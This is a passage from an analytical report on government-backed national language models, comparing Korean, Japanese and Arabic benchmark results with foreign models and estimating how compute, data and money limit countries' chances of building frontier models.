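The developers' own results for their second-round models are much more favourable. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) and Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) both give scores on CLIcK, a test of Korean culture and language, and KMMLU-Pro, which uses professional licence exams. Each company also tested DeepSeek-V4 Flash and got scores within half a point of the other's, so their results are roughly comparable.

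| Model | CLIcK | KMMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K2 (South Korea) | 91.6 | 80.5 |
| Solar Open 2 (South Korea) | 90.7 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (United States) | 89.6 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash (China) | 89.2–89.6 | 78.8–78.9 |
| GLM-5.1 (China) | 88.8 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.5 (China) | 88.4 | 78.4 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (China) | 80.9 | 73.4 |

The Korean models lead on CLIcK by only a point or two. On non-Korean tests, A.X K2 was the best of its group on two hard mathematics tests but well behind on coding in a terminal, scoring 36.0 to Kimi-K2.6's 65.9. SK Telecom compared its model only with open-weight models, and Upstage's comparison also included closed models, but only their cheaper, faster versions.

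Upstage also ran a blind comparison of Solar Open 2 and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Evaluators preferred Solar in 44% of cases and DeepSeek in 27%. Solar's advantage was greatest on honesty, safety and alignment, which included the perspective a model took on disputed Korean issues. The two were level on general usability. Benchmarks whose questions have one correct answer would miss much of this local fit. However, Upstage both made Solar and designed the comparison.

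### Japanese, Malay and other languages

Small Japanese models have also scored lower than large foreign ones on tests of Japanese. *YOMI-Bench* (2026) measures how well models read kanji, the Chinese characters used in Japanese, whose pronunciation depends on the word. Overall, five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read them better than four Japanese models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, one of them a Swallow model. The commercial models are general-purpose, so large amounts of training seem to have outweighed specialisation, but the difference in size makes it hard to say how much the Japanese training text helped.

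On *JAMMEval* (2026), a test of Japanese questions about images, Gemini 3 Pro scored above 90% on all seven tasks. Sarashina2.2-Vision, a Japanese model with three billion parameters, beat models of similar size on the tasks about Japanese culture.

*JP-TL-Bench* (2026) compared models in pairs on translation from Japanese into English. Gemini 3 Flash won 97% of its comparisons, and Chotto, from the Tokyo company Shisa AI, won 87%. GPT-4o won 82%, and the 70-billion-parameter Swallow model based on Llama 3.3 won 68%. Training on Japanese text had not improved the first Swallow models' translation in this direction either.

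The claims for ILMU, Malaysia's model, are harder to check. *Buy versus Build an LLM* repeats the claim that ILMU outperforms global models on Malay benchmarks, without giving scores or naming the benchmarks or the models it beat. ILMU could have beaten only small models, not frontier ones. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) offers a suitable test. It adapts a test of following instructions to Malay culture and reports results for more than 20 other models.

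In Europe, Latxa on local questions in Basque and TildeOpen in translation came within a few points of closed American models.

The table gives the best national and best foreign scores from the 2026 tests. The figures for questions built from Korean exams combine the two kinds of such questions in *KLEAR*.

| Test and date | Best national model | Best foreign model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Translation from Japanese, share of comparisons won (January) | Chotto: 87% | Gemini 3 Flash: 97% |
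| Korean culture and language, Upstage's test (July) | Solar Open 2: 90.7% | GPT-5.4 mini: 89.6% |
| Korean culture and language, SK Telecom's test (August) | A.X K2: 91.6% | DeepSeek-V4 Flash: 89.6% |
| General ability index (August) | Motif 3: 47 | Claude Opus: 63 |
| Basic science in Korean (October) | Kanana 2: 95.4% | Claude Opus 4.7: 99.1% |
| Common sense in Korean (October) | EXAONE 4.0: 69.8% | Claude Opus 4.7: 93.4% |
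| Following instructions in Korean (October) | Kanana 2: 76.6% | Gemma 4: 85.0% |
| Questions built from Korean exams (November) | K-EXAONE: 47% | GPT-6.1 Sol: 92% |

The national models lead only in the two tests that their own developers ran.

### Why local benchmarks mislead

Many tests in smaller languages are translations from English, and translation can change what they measure. An instruction to write everything in capital letters makes no sense in Chinese, and a story about Thanksgiving is less natural in Hindi than one about Diwali. Zeng and colleagues found that machine-translated questions understated models' accuracy by 7% to 22% compared with versions adapted to local language and culture. *Constructing Korean Benchmark Suite for Reliable Evaluation of Foundation Models*, the paper behind the October study from Seoul, notes that literal translation can also make a task harder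 or easier. Its tests are careful adaptations of English ones, so they are better evidence of general ability in Korean than of knowledge about Korea.

Korea's first public leaderboard had this weakness too. It consisted largely of translated English tests, and *Open Ko-LLM Leaderboard2* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) acknowledges that higher scores on it did not match improvements in the models' actual quality.

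Other benchmarks have become too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. GPT-4o had already scored 87.6% on Chae and colleagues' sample of CLIcK questions in 2024, and five of the seven models in the developers' table now score between 88% and 91%, with A.X K2 just above them. CLIcK has 1,995 questions, so chance could easily shift a score by a percentage point. For the *KLEAR* study, GPT-5.4 classified 7,340 questions from CLIcK and two other Korean benchmarks, and 61% needed only a remembered fact. Scores were also bunched near the top on the Korean agency's benchmark in the national contest, where the average was 87% of the available points.

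Training on the test questions, known as contamination, also raises a model's scores. KMMLU, a widely used Korean exam benchmark, contained errors and contaminated questions. *From KMMLU-Redux to Pro* (2025) reports a manual review that kept 2,587 of its questions, and introduces a second test built from official licence exams. LG's EXAONE team publishes both replacements and is also competing in the national programme, so it supplies some of the tests used to judge its competitors.

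Training on similar tasks is a subtler problem, because it can improve a model for real users as well as raise its score. SK Telecom uses its own Korean test suite to find weaknesses, adds what it learns to the training data and then tests the new model on the same suite. A.X K2 beat its predecessor on all 26 tasks, but an outsider cannot tell how much of the gain would carry over to other tasks. Even so, A.X K2 had mixed results on the company's test of Korean manufacturing knowledge, which is based partly on national industrial standards. It came first overall because it was better at declining questions that had no answer, but it ranked fourth of six, behind three Chinese models, on the questions that did have one.

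Upstage's benchmark of Korean office work shows how much one test can affect an average. Solar Open 1 scored 3.4 on it, and Solar Open 2, after training on office scenarios, scored 86.8. Across all nine Korean tests in Upstage's report, Solar Open 2 averaged 4.6 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini. Without the three tests that Upstage made itself, its lead is about one point.

The choice of comparison models and judges matters as much as the choice of questions. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) compares a Japanese team's model in conversation mainly with a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model and includes GPT-5.4 as a reference. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, so it scored its own answers as well as those of the other models.

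Academic tests can instead favor the foreign models. *YOMI-Bench* compared Japanese models of 13 billion parameters or fewer with GPT-5, and *JAMMEval* let Gemini 3 Pro reason before answering while every other model had to answer directly. The two Korean studies from late 2026 used newer foreign models than Korean ones. None of the tests in the 2026 table compared a second-round Korean model with the strongest closed models on questions about Korea.

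## How compute limits what national data can do

Every team in South Korea's contest had Korean text, yet the best team's model scored 16 points below Anthropic's Claude Opus on a test of general ability. A difference in computing power may explain some of that gap. The formula C ≈ 6ND, where *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens, gives a rough estimate of the difference in compute between national and frontier models.

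### Jais 2 beside a frontier run

Few national projects have had as much text in their own language as Jais 2. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi developed this Arabic-centred model with the Emirati company Inception and the American chipmaker Cerebras. According to *Jais 2* (2026), the team trained it from scratch on 624 billion tokens of Arabic and about 1.6 trillion tokens of other web text, mathematics and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team's design experiments used 31 training tokens per parameter. That gives

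70 billion × 31 ≈ 2.2 trillion tokens

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²³ operations.

The token count matches the training data, since 624 billion and 1.6 trillion also add up to about 2.2 trillion.

Compute figures for frontier models are harder to find because most developers keep them secret. A database of training runs maintained by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, lists xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Larger runs may have taken place since.

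In a rare official disclosure in December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, this figure includes the training that follows pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

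| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with Jais 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 0.4 times |
| Jais 2 | 70 billion | 2.2 trillion | 9.2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 times |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Not published | Not published | Under 10²⁶ | Up to 110 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not published | Not published | About 5 × 10²⁶ | 540 times |

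Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the compute gap between Jais 2 and Grok 4 equals about four years of growth. Apertus is much closer to the frontier than Jais 2, but a Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations would still have used 16 times as much compute as Apertus.

The gap is also large in dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts operations into dollars by assuming that H100-class chips run at 15% to 35% of their top speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. On those assumptions, pretraining Jais 2 would cost between $1 million and $5 million, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Jais 2 ran on Cerebras machines, so its true cost may differ. Latam-GPT's reported funding was $550,000.

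The 624 billion Arabic tokens made up 28% of Jais 2's main training mix. If a frontier run also used 31 tokens per parameter, its model would have *D*/31 parameters, so C = 6D²/31, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 23 trillion tokens. The Arabic text would make up 2.7% of those tokens, or 1.2% in a run the size of Grok 4's. These shares are probably a little low, because part of the compute in both cases went to later stages of training. If only half of the 10²⁶ operations were pretraining, the Arabic share would be about 4%.

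### Twice the text or ten times the compute

The scaling law from Longpre and colleagues splits a model's avoidable loss into a penalty for limited size and a penalty for limited text. We can therefore use it to compare how much Jais 2 would improve with twice as much Arabic text or with ten times as much compute.

The comparison uses the constants that Longpre and colleagues fitted for English, including the exponent of 0.41, because they give no full set for Arabic. It counts each token in another language as a tenth of a token in the test language, which is an invented weight. It assumes that the tenfold increase in compute raises model size and training text equally, by a factor of 3.2 each, and that all the extra text is non-Arabic. The English column counts all non-Arabic text as English.

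| Case | Parameters | Arabic tokens | Other tokens | Penalty in Arabic | Penalty in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 as built | 70 billion | 624 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.068 | 0.055 |
| Twice the Arabic text | 70 billion | 1.25 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Ten times the compute | 221 billion | 624 billion | 6.4 trillion | 0.053 | 0.032 |

Doubling the Arabic text cuts the penalty in English by 1%, while using ten times the compute cuts it by 41%. Doubling the weight assumed for Arabic raises the 1% reduction to only 2%. English loss is the closer proxy for general ability. In the Japanese study, general ability correlated with total compute and had little to do with the amount of Japanese text.

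In Arabic the two options are much closer. Doubling the text cuts the penalty by 16%, and ten times the compute cuts it by 23%. The result depends heavily on how much a foreign token is worth relative to an Arabic one. If it is worth a twentieth as much, the two options cut the penalty equally. If it is worth nothing, doubling the Arabic text cuts the penalty by 19%, against 9% for the extra compute. Local text therefore matters most to a language that gains little from text in other languages, as the transfer experiments also suggested.

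A frontier developer could match Jais 2's Arabic loss with much less Arabic text. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations included 230 billion Arabic tokens, about 1% of its total. With the weight of a tenth, its Arabic penalty would be 0.038, compared with 0.068 for Jais 2. With a weight of a hundredth, the two models' penalties would be about equal, at 0.070 and 0.073.

These are long extrapolations, since the law comes from models of at most eight billion parameters. They also concern average loss, which is a poor measure of whether a model knows a particular fact about Iraq or Morocco. Models transfer facts poorly between languages and scripts, so extra compute spent on English text would not teach a model most of these facts. The Jais team added 26 billion tokens of expert-checked religious text, along with poetry, literature and text in 17 Arabic dialects. These additions are a small part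 of the corpus, but they could matter a great deal for local knowledge while hardly changing the loss.

### Compute beyond the main training run

Frontier developers now get much of a model's skill from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Pretraining loss does not measure these gains, so the comparison above leaves them out.

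Reinforcement learning needs little text but a lot of computing. The model has to write many attempts at each problem, and generating them one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at no more than 20% of their top speed during this stage, so each operation takes more chip time than in pretraining. A country could build good problems from its own school exams or court cases, but it would still need the chips to train on them.

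Producing synthetic data also takes compute. By the rule of thumb behind the formula, a model performs about 2*N* operations to generate a token and 6*N* to train on one. Generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or 15% of what Jais 2's pretraining took. ILMU and Latam-GPT both use synthetic text, and the compute needed to generate it rises with the size of the model used.

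Experiments usually cost more than the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of training the models those companies released.

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (China) | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
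| MiniMax (China) | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Besides final training runs, the three companies used their research compute for tests at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. If a developer uses a tenth of its research compute for final runs, a model that costs $120 million to $560 million to train needs a research compute budget of $1.2 billion to $5.6 billion. The estimates of how companies divide their compute have wide margins of error, and three companies are a small sample.

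A team that follows others can save some of the compute that experiments require. The Jais team chose its data mix after 56 small studies on models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Even if every study had used the largest size, the total would have been about 5% of the main run's compute. The team needed so little partly because it built on published designs and scaling results from larger developers.

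AI chips are concentrated in two countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $5 billion a year that some in India have proposed for a national AI fund would cover about six weeks of that spending.

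### Mistral Large 4

France has far more text than most countries that build their own models, and it is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer. In October 2026, Mistral released Large 4, a model with about a trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis, whose index South Korea used in its contest, gave it a score of 38. Downing (2026), in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that this put it behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

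It was still the best model from outside the United States and China. Korea's Motif 3 held that position in August with a score of 47, so Artificial Analysis has probably changed its index since then, and the two scores are not comparable.

Mistral had ample French text and the rest of the public web to train on, but its models did not reach the frontier. This doesn't prove that a lack of compute held it back, because Mistral has not published how much it used, and the Chinese developers also have fewer chips than their American rivals. Z.ai, for example, spent only $216 million on compute for research in the year to mid-2025, although that figure has probably risen since. Differences in methods and engineering must explain some of the ranking.

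### China's text and chips

China is a better test of whether text is enough. FineWeb-2, which does not cover English, has 544 billion words of Mandarin, more than for any other language except Russian. China also has several strong laboratories, and Chinese models have beaten American ones on some questions about China. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest scores in the August index.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of the Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much electricity the chips inside could use, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.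 That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. They think only two other Chinese sites are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The main cause is that Huawei's chips lag behind NVIDIA's because of American export controls. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the performance of NVIDIA's H100, while NVIDIA's newer B200 has 2.5 times that of the H100. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as NVIDIA.

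The gap may also widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest site's capacity would more than quadruple by early 2028.

Even so, Horinger is big enough to train a strong model. With chips running at 30% of their top speed, it would finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks, and Colossus 2 would finish in three or four days. The difference matters more for a developer's other work. If the final run used a tenth of a research programme's chip time, the whole programme would occupy Horinger for about 16 months and Colossus 2 for about five weeks. A developer with more chips can test more ideas in a year while also serving its customers.

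China therefore fits the view that compute limits what a country can do with abundant text, but only loosely. Chinese laboratories can also rent chips abroad and use several sites, and they have stayed close enough to the frontier to beat every European model. Still, if China trails with one of the world's largest stocks of text and about 10% of global AI compute, a country with much less of both is unlikely to lead through its text.

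### BloombergGPT

In 2023, Bloomberg, an American company that sells financial news and data, tried something similar with private data. It trained BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters, from scratch. Bloomberg assembled 363 billion tokens of financial text from the web, news, company filings and its own archive, along with 345 billion tokens of general text. The model beat open general models of the time, including the much larger BLOOM, on most financial tests.

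OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT. Later in 2023, Li, Chan and colleagues, from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan, compared the two models in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 was clearly better at judging the sentiment of financial text. It also correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at identifying the names of people, companies and places in financial documents.

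Training BloombergGPT on 569 billion tokens took about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. For GPT-4, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' top speed, that is about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, over 100 times as many as BloombergGPT. A run of 10²⁶ operations would exceed Jais 2's compute by about the same ratio.

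Bloomberg's own writing came to about 5 billion tokens, less than 1% of the collection, and most of the financial text came from the web. A country building a national model may likewise hold much less exclusive text than it first appears to. The comparison with GPT-4 shows that a hundred times more compute could outweigh a large collection of specialist text, even on the specialist's own subject. It does not show that Bloomberg's text was useless, because nobody published a version of GPT-4 trained with it.

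### Efficient training and distillation

Compute alone does not determine which models are most capable. Grok 4 used at least five times as much as most Claude models of 2026, yet several of those models later advanced the frontier. The publication Transformer reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company found that training the model to reason gave similar gains at lower cost. Jais 2 trained on about a seventh as many tokens as Llama 3.1 70B, yet its developers report that it had the best results among the open models they tested on two general tests of Arabic.

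Such savings could help a country with few chips. backslashN thinks Anthropic's figures suggest that smaller developers may soon train powerful models. Nesov guesses that methods available since 2026 make pretraining compute go about three times as far. But a country that started with a hundredth of the frontier developers' compute would still be far behind after adopting these methods, and the frontier developers already use them. Those developers find the methods through experiments that take up most of their research budgets. Once the methods are public, everyone benefits, but developers with more chips can apply them at a larger scale.

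Distillation is a cheaper alternative. A developer trains its model on answers from a stronger one, copying some of the stronger model's skills without repeating the research. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per exchange, that would be about 13 billion tokens, less than 1% of the text used to train Jais 2.

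Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should be able to put more of their compute into final training runs, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that idea, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound.

Distillation eases the compute limit for a national team but makes its own data less important, since the general skill comes from a foreign model. The team also depends on a provider that can detect the copying and cut off access. Foreign developers can also distill national models. If a ministry trains a model on a closed archive and releases the model, anyone can have it write about the archive's subjects and train another model on the output.

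### If public text runs out

Frontier developers may already be close to using all the good text on the public web. HPLT 3.0 contains 30 trillion tokens of cleaned web text. At 31 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 23 trillion tokens, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ needs 51 trillion. If that ratio stays fixed, the number of tokens needed grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute raises it by a factor of 2.2 each year. Other estimates of the supply are higher. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues put the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to use it up between 2026 and 2032.

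Exclusive text becomes more valuable when public text is scarce. This is the best argument that restricted data can improve general ability, and the scaling law allows a rough test of it. If a country adds an exclusive archive of 600 billion tokens, about the size of Jais 2's Arabic corpus, to 30 trillion tokens of public text, the total rises by 2% and the penalty for limited text falls by less than 1%. Adding the copyrighted Norwegian books and newspapers instead, at 44 billion tokens, would lower the penalty by less than 0.1%.

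Reusing the public text would reduce the same penalty much more. If a second pass were worth 91% of the first, as in the earlier Hindi example, it would cut the penalty by 23%. Heavy repetition eventually does harm, though.

An archive could help a model more than its size suggests if its text were unusually good. If each of the 600 billion tokens improved a model as much as ten ordinary tokens, the penalty would fall by about 7%. Newspapers helped much more than fiction in the Norwegian experiment, but the experiment did not test mathematics or coding. Engineering records, laboratory data or medical files might improve more general skills than newspapers do. A country would have to test this with the same kind of experiment, and privacy law would keep many of these records out of a public model.

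Developers can also use synthetic data and reinforcement learning to keep improving a model without new human writing, but both need compute. If these methods keep working, a shortage of public text will favour the developers with the most chips. If they stop working, frontier developers will be willing to pay far more for archives, and owners who had planned to reserve their text for a national model will have a stronger reason to sell it.

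## What the evidence means for forecasting frontier builders

A country's chance of building a frontier model depends mainly on chips, money and people, because a national archive adds little to the public text available to every developer. Judging by what they fund, most governments agree.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, publishes the Sovereign AI Index, a list of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. To qualify, a project must serve national strategic interests and receive substantial public money. In January 2026 the Index listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, 50 of them language models, according to consensusdrift, a newsletter by one of the Index's compilers. Developers had disclosed their approach for 40 of the language models. They were starting from scratch on 17, building on open-weight models for 19 and doing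 both for four.

By June the Index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* classes 59% of them as infrastructure, such as data centres and supercomputers, 32% as models and only 9% as data projects. Only about two of the 41 projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026 were for data. These counts somewhat understate the work on data, because some model projects, such as Latam-GPT, also gather their own text.

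### A screen for frontier builders

A forecaster can check a country against five requirements, starting with those that rule out the most countries. Most of the benchmarks below come from *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), which estimates what it would cost a group of middle powers (sizeable economies without a frontier developer) to build a frontier model. Blackwell is the generation of NVIDIA chips that includes the B200.

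| Requirement | What to look for | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Chips that domestic developers can train on, and electricity to run them | About 3 million Blackwell chips and 5–6 gigawatts |
| Capital | Money already committed | About $500 billion over four years |
| Researchers | People who have trained large models before | About 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical staff |
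| Open weights | Strength and licence of the best models anyone can download | Llama, used in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base model |
| Data | Usable text that rivals cannot get | An archive of 600 billion tokens would add 2% to the public text |

Strength in one requirement can't make up for failing another. A country needs chips to train a frontier model, however large its archive, but it can use public text if it has no archive.

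Leicht's budget includes $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres, $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for subsidies and other payments to maintain voters' support. The rest covers energy, rented computing, foreign coding tools and buying existing companies. The budget has no line for data. Leicht warns that the computing figures could be far off, but expects them to be the right order of magnitude.

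Researchers are harder to count than chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) found that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That includes people who grew up in Europe and now work in California, so the figure is a better guide to whom a country might recruit than to who already works there. Published models are a better guide to working teams. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) reports the South Korean government's count of notable models produced in 2025, which credits the United States with 59, China with 35 and South Korea with eight.

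Past results also give a rough starting probability. According to CNAS, every sovereign model trained from scratch is far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. The Index listed 21 such projects in June 2026. With no successes in 21 attempts, the rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have not yet happened, gives the next attempt a chance of (0 + 1)/(21 + 2), or about 4%. Most of those projects never aimed at the frontier, so a determined attempt with far more money would have better odds.

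### Whose chips to count

A data centre in a country doesn't necessarily help that country's developers. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a brief from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, surveyed the main products that NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as "sovereign". It found that NVIDIA had led or supported packaged data centres in 25 countries, and that OpenAI had 18 national partnerships, about half of them linked to Stargate, its data-centre programme.

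Meinhardt and colleagues argue that these products give countries more control over their data but often deepen their dependence on the seller. A country that builds on NVIDIA's chips would have to rewrite much of its software to switch to AMD's or Intel's. OpenAI's government customers can run its models on local servers but cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems. Decisions made abroad can also delay or stop a project, as when American export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer and OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

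The brief describes products and does not measure how dependent each country was before and after buying them. According to the brief, some of the products also gave local developers their first access to AI chips. Some dependence may be worth accepting for a country that would otherwise have no access. But a forecaster should count only the chips that domestic developers are free to train on, and should treat them as less secure if a foreign government can cut off the supply.

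### The UAE, Japan and Switzerland

The table applies the screen to three countries. The training times assume that a developer uses every chip listed, at 30% of top speed, for a single run of 10²⁶ operations, which is an upper limit for most Claude models of 2026. The 30% figure is realistic, since training the larger Apertus model took about 6 million chip-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, which works out to 29% of an H100's top speed.

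| | UAE | Japan | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Over 4,000 Blackwell chips in Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud | 27,500 Rubin chips, due in June 2028 | 11,000 GH200 chips in the Alps supercomputer |
| Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations | About 13 months | About 3 weeks | About a year |
| Capital | $3.5 billion for that cloud | About $6.3 billion over five years | $9–18 million of chip time for the larger Apertus |
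| Researchers | Team that trained Jais 2 from scratch | About 100 engineers planned | University teams that trained Apertus from scratch |
| Open weights | K2-Think builds on Alibaba's Qwen | Swallow builds on Qwen and GPT-OSS | Apertus needs none |
| Data | 624 billion Arabic tokens in Jais 2 | 331 billion words of Japanese in FineWeb-2, plus factory data | Public web text |
| General frontier by 2030 | Unlikely | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |

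The UAE's announced plans come closest, with a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would be near Leicht's benchmark for power. But the consulting firm BCG (2026) describes the campus as one of the UAE's bets linked to the United States, and OpenAI's Stargate is a partner in the country. Much of the capacity may therefore run American companies' models. The UAE's chances of building a frontier model would be much better if Emirati developers got a large share of that capacity for training.

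Japan's main attempt is Noetra, a company backed by SoftBank, Sony, NEC, Honda and 40 other organisations. According to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026), Noetra plans to build a language model first, then one that also handles images, video and audio, and eventually models for robots. Its planned data centre has a capacity of 140 megawatts (NVIDIA, 2026). By Leicht's figures, that would power about 76,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to some 190,000 H100s. The newer Rubin chips should provide more computing power from the same electricity.

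That would be enough to train a model on the scale of most of this year's Claude models, but not to match the leading models of 2028. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The compute used in frontier training runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If it grew from Grok 4 onwards only as fast as the world's total AI compute, by a factor of about 2.2 a year according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the largest run of mid-2028 would still take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations. That run would occupy Noetra's whole data centre for three years.

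The Japanese government has earmarked about one trillion yen (roughly $6.3 billion) for the project, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). That is a little over 1% of Leicht's budget. SoftBank has invested more than $60 billion in OpenAI, almost ten times as much as the government has earmarked, so Japan's largest investment in frontier AI is in an American company.

Switzerland has a capable team and its own supercomputer, Alps, but no plan or budget to match frontier developers. The Apertus team decided to build its model after Alps came online and wanted to show that developers can train a good model openly while respecting the rights of data owners.

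### The best model for one language

Building a strong model for a single language is much easier. Singapore's team adapted Llama into its 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model using about 200 billion tokens, 64 H200 chips and 128 H100 chips. According to *Buy versus Build*, the work took 76,160 chip-hours. Renting the chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour would cost about $114,000 to $228,000. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra, but most governments could afford the computing.

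Leading in that language is harder. For Japanese and Korean, a forecaster should expect a frontier model to be best on most tests, since the national models in the 2026 comparisons led only where their own developers did the testing. Arabic is less certain, because Jais 2's lead over other open models does not show how it would do against the strongest closed ones. Latxa's Basque results suggest that the chances are better in smaller languages. Apertus is most likely to lead in Romansh, because foreign developers already serve German, French and Italian well, and most Swiss people speak one of those.

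A sovereign model has better odds of being the best among models a government can run itself than of being the best overall. According to CNAS, Ticino's version of Apertus translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout.

*Buy versus Build* sets out seven criteria for a government choosing between a foreign model and its own:

- control over the model and the values it expresses
- privacy, safety and security
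- cost
- economic and regional development
- talent, hardware and energy
- fit with the country's languages, culture and law
- how costs and capabilities will change over time

National text mostly affects how well a model fits a country's language, culture and law. The paper draws on its authors' work on SEA-LION and Apertus, which gives them inside knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for building national models. Even so, they advise governments with limited resources to adapt an open model, and warn that local knowledge doesn't guarantee a useful product. New York City shut down a legal chatbot, which had cost more than $600,000, because its advice was unreliable.

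SEA-LION's developers found local data expensive to collect. They had to interview people in the field because there was little text online about rural farming or the lives of migrant workers. After high-profile copyright lawsuits, data owners raised their prices. The team later cut its main model from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters because users in the region wanted something cheaper to run.

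### If conditions change

Changes in the supply of models, chips or archives would affect the two forecasts differently.

| Change | Reaching the general frontier | Best model for one language |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight releases stop | Somewhat harder | Much harder after a few years |
| Chip exports tighten | Close to impossible for most countries | Little change |
| A state withholds its archives | Almost no change | Slightly easier for the national model on local facts |

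Open-weight releases could well become rarer. Meta's AI chief said the company's Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form, and Alibaba has signalled a more closed approach, according to consensusdrift. Teams could keep the models they have already downloaded, but those would fall behind as closed models improved. Among the projects in the table, Swallow would be affected most and Apertus least.

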